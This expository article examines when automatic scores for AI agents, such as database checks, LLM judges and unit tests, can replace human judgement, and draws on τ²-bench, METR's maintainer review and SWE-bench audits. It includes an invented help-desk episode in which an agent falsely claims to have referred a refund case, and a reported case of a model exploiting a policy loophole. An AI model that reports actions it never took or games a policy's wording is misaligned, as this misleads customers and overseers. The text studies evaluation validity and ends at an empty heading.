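# Scoring AI agents with an automatic quality proxy instead of human judgement, and when the result is valid

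## What a quality proxy is and what it replaces

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools to do things like edit files, search a website or change database records. A quality proxy is an automatic score that stands in for a direct measurement of how good the agent's work is. The score may come from a test suite, a comparison of database records, or a second language model that grades the agent's work. Developers use such scores to choose between models, catch faults before release and report progress. The quality they want to know about, called the target quality, is usually harder to compute. An example is whether the person who asked for the work can use it.

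Tests of earlier language models mostly paired a question with an answer key. An agent leaves both a transcript, which is the full record of its messages and tool calls, and whatever it changed along the way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026, distinguishes the two using the example of a booking agent. The transcript may end with the agent telling the customer that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Several routes can lead to the same outcome, and many requests have more than one acceptable outcome. The guide therefore advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Without a single right answer to compare against, the evaluation's designer has to decide which part of the evidence counts.

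### A customer-service task in τ²-bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of such a decision. This widely used benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, simulates the help desks of an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. The airline has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets six tools that read from this database, six that write to it, and a policy document of a few pages. Under the policy, passengers cannot change basic economy flights but can pay to move to a higher cabin. Before making any change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. The tools do not enforce the rules on cancellations and flight changes, so an agent that ignores the policy can carry out a forbidden cancellation.

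The customer is also a language model, called a user simulator. It receives a short scenario that sets out who it is, why it is calling, what it knows and what it will accept. In one airline scenario, Sophia Silva wants to book the same flight she took on May 10, does not remember the flight number, and will pay up to $500. If the price is higher, she drops her second passenger. Its general instructions are to reveal information only as the agent asks for it, invent nothing, and end the conversation once its goal is met. The simulator does not always follow them. Annotators who reviewed 100 airline conversations found 47 simulator errors, 13 of them serious enough to stop the agent from completing the task, so some apparent agent failures are caused by the simulator.

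After the conversation ends, a database check compares the final database with the one that a reference solution would have left. This is the central test, but a task can also check whether the agent told the customer certain facts, whether particular tool calls occurred, whether the final state meets some condition, or whether a plain-English statement about the conversation is true ("the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"). Each task specifies which of these criteria count. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an Amazon study that compares ways of scoring these same conversations, reports that the result is fully deterministic on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, a language model scores some of the plain-English statements, but only after the database check has passed. In the new banking domain of Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the version released in March 2026, success still depends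 on correct updates to the database, and the polish of the conversation does not count.

### One conversation, four scores

In an invented airline episode, Dana Reyes booked a basic economy ticket four days ago, without insurance, and now wants a refund because her plans have changed. The policy allows a cancellation only if the ticket was booked within the last 24 hours, it is a business ticket, the airline has cancelled the flight, or insurance covers the reason. None of these applies, so the agent must refuse. It looks up the reservation and explains that the fare does not qualify. When Dana pleads, the agent tells her that it has passed her case to the refunds team, which will write to her within a week. The policy mentions no refunds team, and the transcript contains no tool call that passed her case on. Dana thanks the agent and ends the conversation.

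| Scorer | Evidence | Score | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | Final and expected database | Pass | The reservation is intact in both |
| LLM judge | Policy, transcript, written criteria | 4 out of 5 | Correct refusal, courteous tone, no alternative offered |
| Customer | Her own side of the conversation | 6 out of 7 | The agent was kind and a refund seems likely |
| Expert reader | Policy, transcript, experience of help desks | Fail | The agent made up a refund review |

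The database check worked as designed, and Dana's rating is reasonable given what she could see. The transcript contained the evidence, but the LLM judge, a language model that scores the transcript against written criteria, gave it too little weight. Adding a criterion that every action the agent reports must have a matching tool call might have changed the judge's score. If the agent had given in and cancelled the ticket, it would have failed the database check, and Dana would have been even happier.

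Dana's case is invented, but its structure is common. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic checks for agent tasks, counts 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, close to half of the domain, on which the reference solution changes nothing in the database. On those tasks, a database check gives the same result for a correct refusal, a rude or dishonest refusal, and an agent that did nothing at all. Only the task's other criteria can distinguish them.

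The opposite error has occurred with a real model. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report released with the model in November 2025, describes conversations in which a customer asked to change a basic economy flight. The benchmark's correct answer was to refuse. But the policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin, and lets passengers in other cabins change flights, so the model upgraded the customer first and then changed the flight. The check scored this as a failure. Anthropic's guide to evaluations calls the result a better solution for the user, whereas the system card calls it a route to an outcome the policy was meant to prevent. Both descriptions are accurate, and whether the result should count as a failure depends on whether the evaluation is meant to measure service to the customer or obedience to the airline.

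*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) reports that an LLM judge and a programmatic check agreed on 74% of the 99 retail conversations that both had graded. Because most conversations passed, that is barely more agreement than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09). In the Amazon study, three people rated their satisfaction with 150 airline and retail conversations without knowing the results, and 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying had failed the task. The failure rate among all 150 was 57.3%, so a satisfied rating carried no information about success. However, "failed" here means failed by the benchmark's own reward, which the loophole cases show is sometimes wrong, so some of the disagreement may come from raters seeing good work that the check rejected.

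### The families of proxy and their evidence

Proxies differ most in the evidence they use. A programmatic check, such as a unit test for a coding agent, is fixed code that inspects the result, which may be a database, a file, or a program's output. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, a solution passes only if the previously failing tests now succeed and the others still do. Such a check is cheap to run, it gives the same verdict every time, and a developer can trace any failure to a line of code. But anything its author left out has no effect on the score, and in Dana's case that included everything the agent said.

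A comparison with a reference answer is narrower still, since it needs only the agent's final answer and a stored correct one. It works where the question has one answer and the format is predictable. Small mismatches can lower a score substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results, partly because the grader required "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". Anthropic reports a score of 95% after its staff fixed this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup. The τ²-bench database check is similar because it also compares against a stored solution. The existence of a reservation is a verified outcome, but the task's author decided in advance whether it should exist, and that judgement can be wrong. Sierra's March 2026 release corrected wrong expected actions in the older airline, retail and telecom tasks.

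An LLM judge can use any evidence that fits in its prompt, so the choice of evidence matters. To test this, Bodhwani and colleagues built two judges. One is prompted as an operations supervisor. It sees the customer's goal and the full transcript, including tool calls, and puts policy and resolution first. The other is prompted as a shopper, sees only the conversation, and rates how it felt. Across about 3,700 transcripts, 40.2% of the conversations had failed the task. The failure rate was 20.0% among conversations the supervisor accepted and 32.7% among those that satisfied the shopper. The shopper did no better than chance at telling individual successes from failures. The same models were used for both judges, so the difference comes from the instructions and the evidence.

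Some judges can also use tools to query the database, run the code or open the finished product, instead of relying on the transcript. For example, the app-building company Bolt has browser agents that try out the applications its own agent has written. In Dana's case, a judge with tools could look for the referral to the refunds team and find none. Such a judge costs more per transcript, and because it is also an agent, it can fail in the ways agents do.

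The simplest proxies are crude correlates, features that tend to accompany good work without being part of it, such as length, the number of turns, or whether the conversation ran to its end. They can be useful for a narrow purpose. Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately degraded one model, with tight limits on steps and output and other changes of settings, to get twelve versions of known quality. A single bit recording whether the conversation was completed tracked task success across these versions with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. Human ratings could miss the same fault. A conversation that broke off mid-task, and so achieved nothing, received the highest rating of any degraded version, 4.6 out of 7. But the completion bit detects only one kind of failure, and Dana's conversation would pass because it ended normally.

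### Target quality, validity and reliability

The vocabulary for these failures comes from psychological testing by way of other fields. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) applies it to search engines and to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The paper separates a system's actual effectiveness from its apparent effectiveness, which is the number an evaluation produces, and treats that number as a proxy. Researchers routinely raise the number, but they much less often find out how far it is from actual effectiveness, which is harder.

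It begins with the target quality, the property that the evaluation is meant to measure. Thomas and colleagues consider defining it the hardest and most important step, and they want a definition that an independent researcher could apply consistently. For the airline, the definition might be that the agent did what the policy allows for this customer and that everything it told her was true. Dana's agent clearly fails by that definition. Whether the cabin-upgrade trick passes remains undecided until someone specifies whether "allows" refers to the wording of the policy or its purpose.

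Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. The same database check score has high construct validity for "the records are correct" and low construct validity for "the customer was treated honestly". A false accept is an output that the proxy passes although it lacks the target quality, such as Dana's conversation, which the database check passed. False accepts also occur in coding benchmarks. *Veritas* derived 133 variants from the reference solutions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The official tests accepted 44 variants, but only 34 of those met every requirement of the task, so ten were false accepts. An evaluation can also reject good work, as happened with "96.12".

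Ranking validity is the degree to which a score puts agents in the right order, even if the scores themselves are too high or too low. A judge that gives every agent ten points too many would still identify the best one, but its scores couldn't be used to decide whether any of them is safe to release.

Reliability is how consistent a score is when the measurement is repeated. The database check passes Dana's transcript both times if it is run twice, while an LLM judge might give the transcript a 4 and then a 3. A score must be reliable to be valid, but as Thomas and colleagues point out, a reliable score can still be invalid. Agent scores also vary because the agent and the simulated customer behave differently from run to run, so even a perfectly repeatable check can give a different total when the whole test is run again.

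### Three claims an evaluation can make

People report proxy scores to support three claims: that a particular output is good, that agent A is better than agent B, and that an agent is good enough to use. Evidence that justifies one of these claims may not support the others.

Claiming that a particular output is good requires a proxy that is accurate on individual cases. Accuracy on average isn't enough, because errors that cancel out across a thousand transcripts still make individual scores wrong. In the Amazon study, for example, the supervisor judge halved the failure rate among the conversations it accepted, but one in five of those conversations had still failed.

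That judge looks much stronger when the claim is that *agent A is better than agent B*. Its ranking of 25 agents (14 models, most of them at two settings) had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by task success. Most of that agreement comes from the wide spread of ability among the agents. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 0.1, the judge ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs, compared with fewer than 1% when the difference was large. Developers choosing between release candidates are usually comparing agents with similar success rates.

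Faults in a check can distort a comparison as well, if they affect some agents more than others. After finding the loopholes, Anthropic repaired the airline tasks and scored its models on both versions:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level. After the corrections, their scores differed by ten points, and Opus 4.1 went from seven points behind Sonnet 4.5 to half a point ahead. Half a point on 50 tasks means little, but the loss of the seven-point lead matters to anyone who had relied on it. Anthropic recommended against using the original airline section to compare models.

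The claim that *this agent is good enough to use* has the strictest requirements. The absolute level of the score has to be right, because an airline might deploy an agent that succeeds 88% of the time but not one that succeeds 70% of the time. The test conversations have to resemble real ones, and the customers in τ²-bench are simulated. The agent also has to be consistent, since one that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Finally, someone has to set the bar from outside the evaluation, based on the consequences of a failure. Suppose the airline can accept one invented refund review in a thousand conversations. The database check cannot show whether an agent meets that bar, however many conversations it scores, because the database doesn't record what the agent tells customers. A feasibility study, which tests only whether a method or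 a larger study is worth pursuing, can often meet weaker requirements.

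## The case for scoring agents automatically

In the airline episode, only the expert reader noticed that the agent had made up a refund review. Most people who favour automatic scoring would agree that a careful expert judges a single transcript better, though some now dispute this. Supporters argue for automatic scoring when there are thousands of transcripts, or when a single one takes an hour to judge.

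### What human scoring costs

In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) recorded how long expert judgement took. Three engineers each compared 40 pairs of evaluation packages. The two packages in a pair were for evaluating the same agent, and each contained a plan and the code to carry it out. To decide which was better, the engineers read the agent's source code and the records of its runs, then both plans and both programs. After two hours of training each, they took an average of 68 minutes per pair, or about 136 hours in total.

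Grading a long agent task takes about as much effort as comparing evaluation packages, and more than grading one help-desk conversation. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare AI models' work with a human colleague's on tasks like preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model made three attempts at each of 220 tasks, and three people graded each attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. A grader could rank several pieces of work in one sitting, so the total time may be lower than these figures suggest, but evaluating each new model still requires experts from all 44 occupations.

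An automatic scorer can also help find rare faults. Suppose an airline's agent invents a refund review once in a thousand conversations. Someone who reads 50 transcripts has about a 5% chance of seeing a case. A set of 5,000 transcripts will probably contain about five, and an LLM judge can search them all. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of the conversations without the fault, a person has to read about 55 transcripts instead of 5,000. Many of the judge's flags can be wrong, provided that it rarely misses the fault.

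Repeatability is a more limited advantage with an LLM judge. When Zhou and colleagues ran their judge three times on the same comparisons, any two runs agreed on 84.2% of verdicts. But another run costs little, so a team can take the majority verdict of several. It can also rescore last year's transcripts against this year's criteria without reassembling a panel of experts. This works only if the judge model stays the same, since a different model may score more strictly or leniently.

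### Agreement with people

The evidence that a language model could do the job dates from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 80 two-part questions, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six chatbots. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. On the first part of each question, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people. A judge can exceed the human figure because a scorer that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen person more often than another randomly chosen person does.

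GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer came first, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. The 85% figure excludes these cases and ordinary ties, which together made up about 36% of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 was still level with the human raters, but agreement was much lower than the widely quoted "over 80%". GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where guessing would give 33%.

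When people's choices differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues also showed them GPT-4's reasoning. People considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Defenders of LLM judges can argue from this that some disagreements were human mistakes, although people may also give up a sound opinion because an explanation is fluent.

### Judges that inspect the work

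The answers in that study were short enough to read in full, but an agent may produce a whole folder of code, and a judge that sees only part of it has to guess about the rest. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an agent as the judge. Its 55 tasks each ask for a small AI program and together have 365 requirements, such as saving the results in a particular folder. Three open-source coding agents attempted every task. For each requirement, the judge maps the project's files, finds and opens the relevant ones, and decides whether the agent has met the requirement.

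The researchers tested how much each of these abilities contributed, using the work of one of the three agents, OpenHands. With no access to the project's structure, the judge agreed with human experts on 65% of requirements. Adding a map of the files raised agreement to 76%, adding the ability to read them raised it to 82%, and adding the ability to locate the right one raised it to 90%. Some other additions made the judge worse, such as a memory of its earlier verdicts, which let one mistake lead to others.

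Three experts judged all the work separately, which took 58 hours in total, then spent another 28.5 hours debating their differences until they reached a consensus, which served as the human standard. Averaged over the three coding agents, the agent judge matched that consensus on 88% of requirements, and a plain LLM judge matched it on 70%. A single expert's first verdicts matched it on 87%, even though that expert had helped to form it. A majority vote of the three experts matched it on 94%. On this evidence, the agent judge could replace one expert but not a panel.

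The agent judge took just under two hours and cost $30.58, while the experts took 86.5 hours, which would cost $1,297.50 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour. An AI engineer usually earns far more than that, so the real saving would be larger. The plain judge cost $29.63, almost as much as the agent judge, because it could not select what to read.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) applies the idea to agents that search the web and write up what they find. The answers run to hundreds or thousands of words, and the right answer can change from day to day as prices and stock change. Each of the 130 tasks has its own judge, built around a tree-shaped rubric. The leaves are yes-or-no checks, such as whether a cited page supports the stated price, and each branch combines the results below it. Failing a critical check gives the whole branch a zero, while the other checks earn partial credit. In one task, the agent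 must find five pieces of furniture within a budget. An answer that gets three of them right scores 0.6 if it stays within the budget and zero if it doesn't.

The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603. A language model drafted the scoring scripts and people corrected them in two rounds. Writing the tasks and preparing the scripts took at least 1,000 hours. The scores therefore still depend on human judgement, but people supply it once, in advance. The researchers then ran ten search systems three times each on 120 of the tasks, which produced 3,600 answers. With an average of 34 leaves per tree, scoring them required roughly 120,000 individual checks.

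An evaluator who had not helped build the judges tested them by repeating 720 leaf checks by hand, on answers to 15 tasks. The evaluator and the judges disagreed on 35. A developer of the judges then reviewed those 35 with the evaluator, and they concluded that the evaluator had been wrong in 27 cases and the judge in seven. In the remaining case, two sources gave different years. *Mind2Web 2* therefore reports that its judges are 99% correct. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because nobody re-examined the 685 checks where evaluator and judge agreed, and someone with a stake in the judges helped settle the rest. Still, the unadjusted agreement was 95%, and the errors found were mostly lapses in the evaluator's attention on long, tedious answers.

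Later results are similar. In *MKA*, a benchmark of professional tasks published in November 2026, an agent judge agreed with human raters on 96.2% of verdicts. The criteria were so precise that the raters agreed with each other on 99.8%. The two figures are close, but the judge disagreed with people 19 times as often as they disagreed with each other. Agreement was much lower in *GDPval*, where experts comparing finished work agreed with each other 70.8% of the time and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. None of these percentages is corrected for chance agreement.

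### Bias against sample size

A judge can be wrong about many single outputs and still give a good estimate of an agent's pass rate. Suppose half of an agent's outputs are good, and a judge passes a fifth of the bad ones and fails a tenth of the good ones. The judge is wrong about 15% of outputs, but the two kinds of error partly cancel, so it estimates a pass rate of 55% when the true rate is 50%. Its bias, the amount by which its estimate is off on average, is 5 percentage points. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) reports a real example, in which a metric based on word overlap tracked human scores well across question-answering systems but had a correlation of only 0.31 with human scores on the individual answers of one system.

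Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, generalised this argument for machine translation and text summarisation. Human scores are right on average, but they are expensive, so there are few of them and their average is noisy. Automatic scores are biased, but it is possible to collect so many that their average has almost no noise. Which average is more accurate depends on the size of the bias and the number of human scores.

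The standard error of an estimated pass rate is the typical size of its error due to chance. It equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of independent scores. With a true pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points for 50 human scores and 0.7 for 5,000 proxy scores. The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard error. If the human scores are unbiased, their mean squared error is 7.1², or about 50, while the proxy's is its squared bias plus 0.5. The proxy is therefore more accurate as long as its bias is below √49.5, or about 7 points.

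The threshold falls as people score more outputs:

| Human scores | Expert time at 68 minutes each | Standard error | Bias below which 5,000 proxy scores are more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57 hours | 7.1 points | 7.0 points |
| 200 | 227 hours | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1,133 hours | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |

Whether a real automatic grader is better than human scoring can depend on how many human scores are available. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the automatic grader was on average 6.4 points more lenient than human graders. A bias of that size would make the grader slightly better than 50 human scores and clearly worse than 200, though the comparison is rough because the paper's scores include partial credit.

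Wei and Jia tested the argument on 1,324 pairs of translation systems, measuring how often each method identified the better one. BERTScore, a metric that uses a language model to compare a translation with a reference, did as well as about 600 human judgements per system. The argument failed in summarisation, where the metrics they tried would have chosen the wrong system in 29% to 38% of pairs even with unlimited outputs to score. A large sample reduces the noise in a metric's scores but not the bias, which isn't guaranteed to be small.

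The calculation also needs 5,000 independent scores. Running each of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks 100 times would measure very precisely how an agent does on those 50, but would leave uncertainty about how it would do on other requests. The human scores also have to be right on average, an assumption that Wei and Jia make but acknowledge may not hold.

### When two agents share a bias

The case for proxies is stronger when the aim is only to find the better of two agents. If the agents' true pass rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the proxy's biases on them are *b*₁ and *b*₂, the difference between their proxy scores will on average be (*p*₁ − *p*₂) + (*b*₁ − *b*₂). The biases cancel if they are equal, however large they are.

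Suppose one agent is better by 5 points, with both pass rates near 50%. With 50 human scores for each agent, the difference has a standard error of 10 points, so people would pick the wrong agent about 31% of the time. With 5,000 proxy scores for each, the standard error is 1 point, and a proxy that is 20 points too harsh on both agents would almost never rank them wrongly. Testing both agents on the same tasks can reduce the noise further. The noise then depends on how much the difference between the two scores varies from task to task, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, and that variation is small if the same tasks are hard for both agents. Using the same tasks helps human scoring too.

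The proxy's bias cancels exactly only if it is the same for both agents. The ranking will still be correct if any difference in bias that favours the worse agent is smaller than the true gap. For example, if two agents have true pass rates of 50% and 60%, the judge that passes a fifth of bad outputs and fails a tenth of good ones would score them 55% and 62%. This inflates the worse agent's score by 5 points and the better agent's by 2, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the better agent stays ahead. It will always stay ahead if the judge does better than chance and makes each kind of error at the same rate on both agents.

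The main objection is that these rates can differ between agents, and the study by Zhuge and colleagues contains a clear example. The figures are the share of requirements that each coding agent met, according to each scorer:

| Coding agent | Experts' consensus | Plain LLM judge | Agent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Pilot | 44.8% | 12.6% | 53.0% |
| OpenHands | 42.9% | 11.5% | 42.6% |
| MetaGPT | 22.1% | 19.4% | 25.4% |

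The plain judge scored GPT-Pilot 32 points too low and OpenHands 31 points too low, so it kept those two in the right order, consistent with the argument. But it scored MetaGPT only 3 points too low, so it ranked the worst of the three agents first. More tasks of the same kind would have made this wrong ranking look more certain. One plausible reason for the smaller error is that MetaGPT saved little code, about 11 lines per task against 273 for GPT-Pilot, so there was less good work for the judge to miss.

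*GDPval* reports a related result, that OpenAI's GPT-5-based grader agreed less well with experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with models' tendency to favour their own responses. They still recommend comparison by experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

Defenders of automatic scoring respond partly by improving the judge. The agent judge, which could find and open the files, ranked the three coding agents in the right order. But it still scored GPT-Pilot 8 points too high and OpenHands almost exactly right, which widened the gap between them from 2 points to 10. Some biases also have specific remedies. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to math questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when they had it solve the question first and then gave it that solution as a reference.

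The other answer is to draw conclusions only from leads too large for the judge's bias to explain. If a hand check suggests that the bias varies by up to 5 points between agents, a 3-point lead could be due to bias alone, but a 15-point lead is still informative. Consistent with this, GPT-4's agreement with people in the MT-Bench study rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and the Amazon study of airline and retail conversations found the same pattern with agents. A judge is also more likely to have the same bias toward two versions of one agent than toward two unrelated systems, at least when the change between versions doesn't affect whatever the judge gets wrong.

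Human evaluation may be impractical for detecting small differences between systems. Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a 1-point difference between translation systems, on a 100-point scale, would take at least 10,000 judgements, even from an annotator who never made a mistake. The five best Chinese-to-English systems in a 2019 competition were within 3 points of each other. In such cases, they argue, a metric may be the only evidence a developer can get. That evidence is weak until someone has used some human scores to check that the metric treats both systems alike.

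## The case for keeping human judgement as the standard

People who want to keep human judgement as the standard can accept the statistical argument for large samples and still object that a proxy scores only the part of quality that somebody found a way to check. An agent can do that part well and the rest badly. For example, its bug fix can pass the tests but confuse another programmer a year later, which is hard to check with code.

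We can write the objection as a formula. Let *u* be the share of an agent's work that someone could use as it stands, *c* the share that passes the automatic check, and *r* the share of passing work that also meets the requirements nobody checked. If the check never rejects usable work, then *u* = *c* × *r*. The proxy measures only *c*, so someone has to measure *r* by applying the full standard. A proxy is safe to use alone when *r* is close to 1, and safe for comparing agents when *r* is about the same for each of them. The best measurements of *r* for agents come from software tasks.

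### METR's review of AI-written code

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores fixes to real bugs by running the project's tests. On a real project, a maintainer (someone in charge of the code) also reads the change and decides whether to accept it. For the study, METR had maintainers review the agents' changes in this way.

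Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. Two of them maintain scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one maintains Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one maintains pytest (a testing tool). These are three of the benchmark's 12 projects and account for 95 of its 500 tasks. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025).

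The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. The projects' usual automatic checks could not run on the old versions of the code, so the maintainers had to rely on being told that the changes had passed a set of tests. Nobody had told the agents to write tests, so the researchers also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favoured the agents.

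Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, which the projects had already accepted. This time they accepted 68%. The researchers took that figure as the best score an agent could reasonably get and divided each agent's acceptance rate by it. An agent whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%.

After this adjustment, the agents' test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, but that maintainers would accept their changes on only about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. So *r* was roughly 0.4 before the adjustment and 0.6 after it. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing changes were unacceptable, even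 allowing for noise in the reviews.

The adjustment treats the rejected human fixes as noise. This has some support, since the maintainers rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so most of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches. But a sample of 47 is small, and the standard error of 2.7 leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. Sampling error alone would allow a true acceptance rate from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The result also holds under a more lenient standard. When the researchers counted any change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, as about 85% of the human fixes were, the agents still scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

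### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the bug or contained errors of their own. Others fixed it but broke other code. The rest had poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions.

These reasons have different implications for the proxy. If a change passes the tests without fixing the bug, the tests missed a failure they were meant to detect, and better tests might have caught it. If a change works but is badly written, the test result is correct, but the maintainer is also judging the quality of the code, which more tests of the same kind would not measure.

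The balance between these faults shifted from model to model, and the test scores gave a misleading picture of when the models improved:

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | What the maintainers' reviews showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable changes, but also more that passed the tests without working properly |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more acceptable changes; many more that failed only on code quality |
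| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly better code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |

Opus 4 scored clearly higher on the tests than 3.7 Sonnet, and Sonnet 4.5 scored barely higher than Opus 4. The maintainers saw little gain in usable work from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, but saw better code from Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 scored level with the two newest Claude models on the tests, although it wrote noticeably worse code. The tests' bias differed between agents because it depended on how well each model wrote the parts that no test covered.

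### Whether the gap is growing

If the gap stayed the same size, developers could still use test scores to follow progress. The study estimated that the agents' test scores rose by 9.6 points a year more than their scores from maintainers, but with a standard error of 5.5, this could be chance. The estimate also depends heavily on which results go into it (standard errors in parentheses):

| Results included | Test score minus maintainer score | Extra yearly gain in test score |
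|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap appears in every row of the table, but the trend varies in size and even direction, so METR is right to call the evidence on the trend weak. The study is good evidence that test scores overstated how usable the agents' code was, but it provides little evidence about whether the overstatement is getting worse.

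The main result also has limits. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it, so the researchers don't claim to have found a ceiling on what agents can do. They tested one agent setup on part of one benchmark, with no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the 68% and made the adjusted gap look larger than it is.

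### The 18-task forerunner

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an earlier and much smaller study, assessed more of what a finished change needs. It compared automatic tests with human judgement on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. Staff then read 15 of its changes and judged that none was usable as it stood.

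Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not implement the task correctly. Apart from incorrect code, the faults were about as common in these four as in the 11 changes that had failed, so the test results were almost no guide to documentation or formatting. Four cases can only suggest this, but it is the pattern one would expect if tests measure one part of quality and the other parts vary independently.

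The staff also estimated how long each change would take to repair. For the four that had passed, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers needed for a typical task. A change that a maintainer would reject can therefore save someone time, and a standard of "usable as it stands" doesn't count that value. The estimates are rough. The staff also knew that an agent had written the code, they were not maintainers of the projects, and the study had no human-written changes for comparison. The March review fixed those last three weaknesses.

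### Tests that reject correct work

The formula *u* = *c* × *r* assumes that the check never rejects usable work. The March review assumed this too, after the maintainers examined the 31 failed changes, from 27 tasks, and found one task where the tests had rejected a valid change. But an audit of the same benchmark found far more faults of this kind.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The company's o3 model had not solved these tasks consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

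The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required one particular implementation. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name is not in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

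The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. Nobody audited the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. Even so, a model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was 80.9%. By early 2026, much of the apparent room for improvement on the benchmark consisted of tasks that an honest attempt would probably fail.

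This can be reconciled with the single case in 27. The engineers asked whether the tests would reject working code, while the maintainers asked whether a change that the tests rejected was good enough to accept. The maintainers' standard is higher, because working code can be unacceptable for other reasons. Their sample was also tiny and did not focus on the hardest tasks.

Human review does not catch every faulty test. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, three engineers to a task, and remove the faulty ones, but the 82 faulty tasks still got through.

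### Leaked solutions

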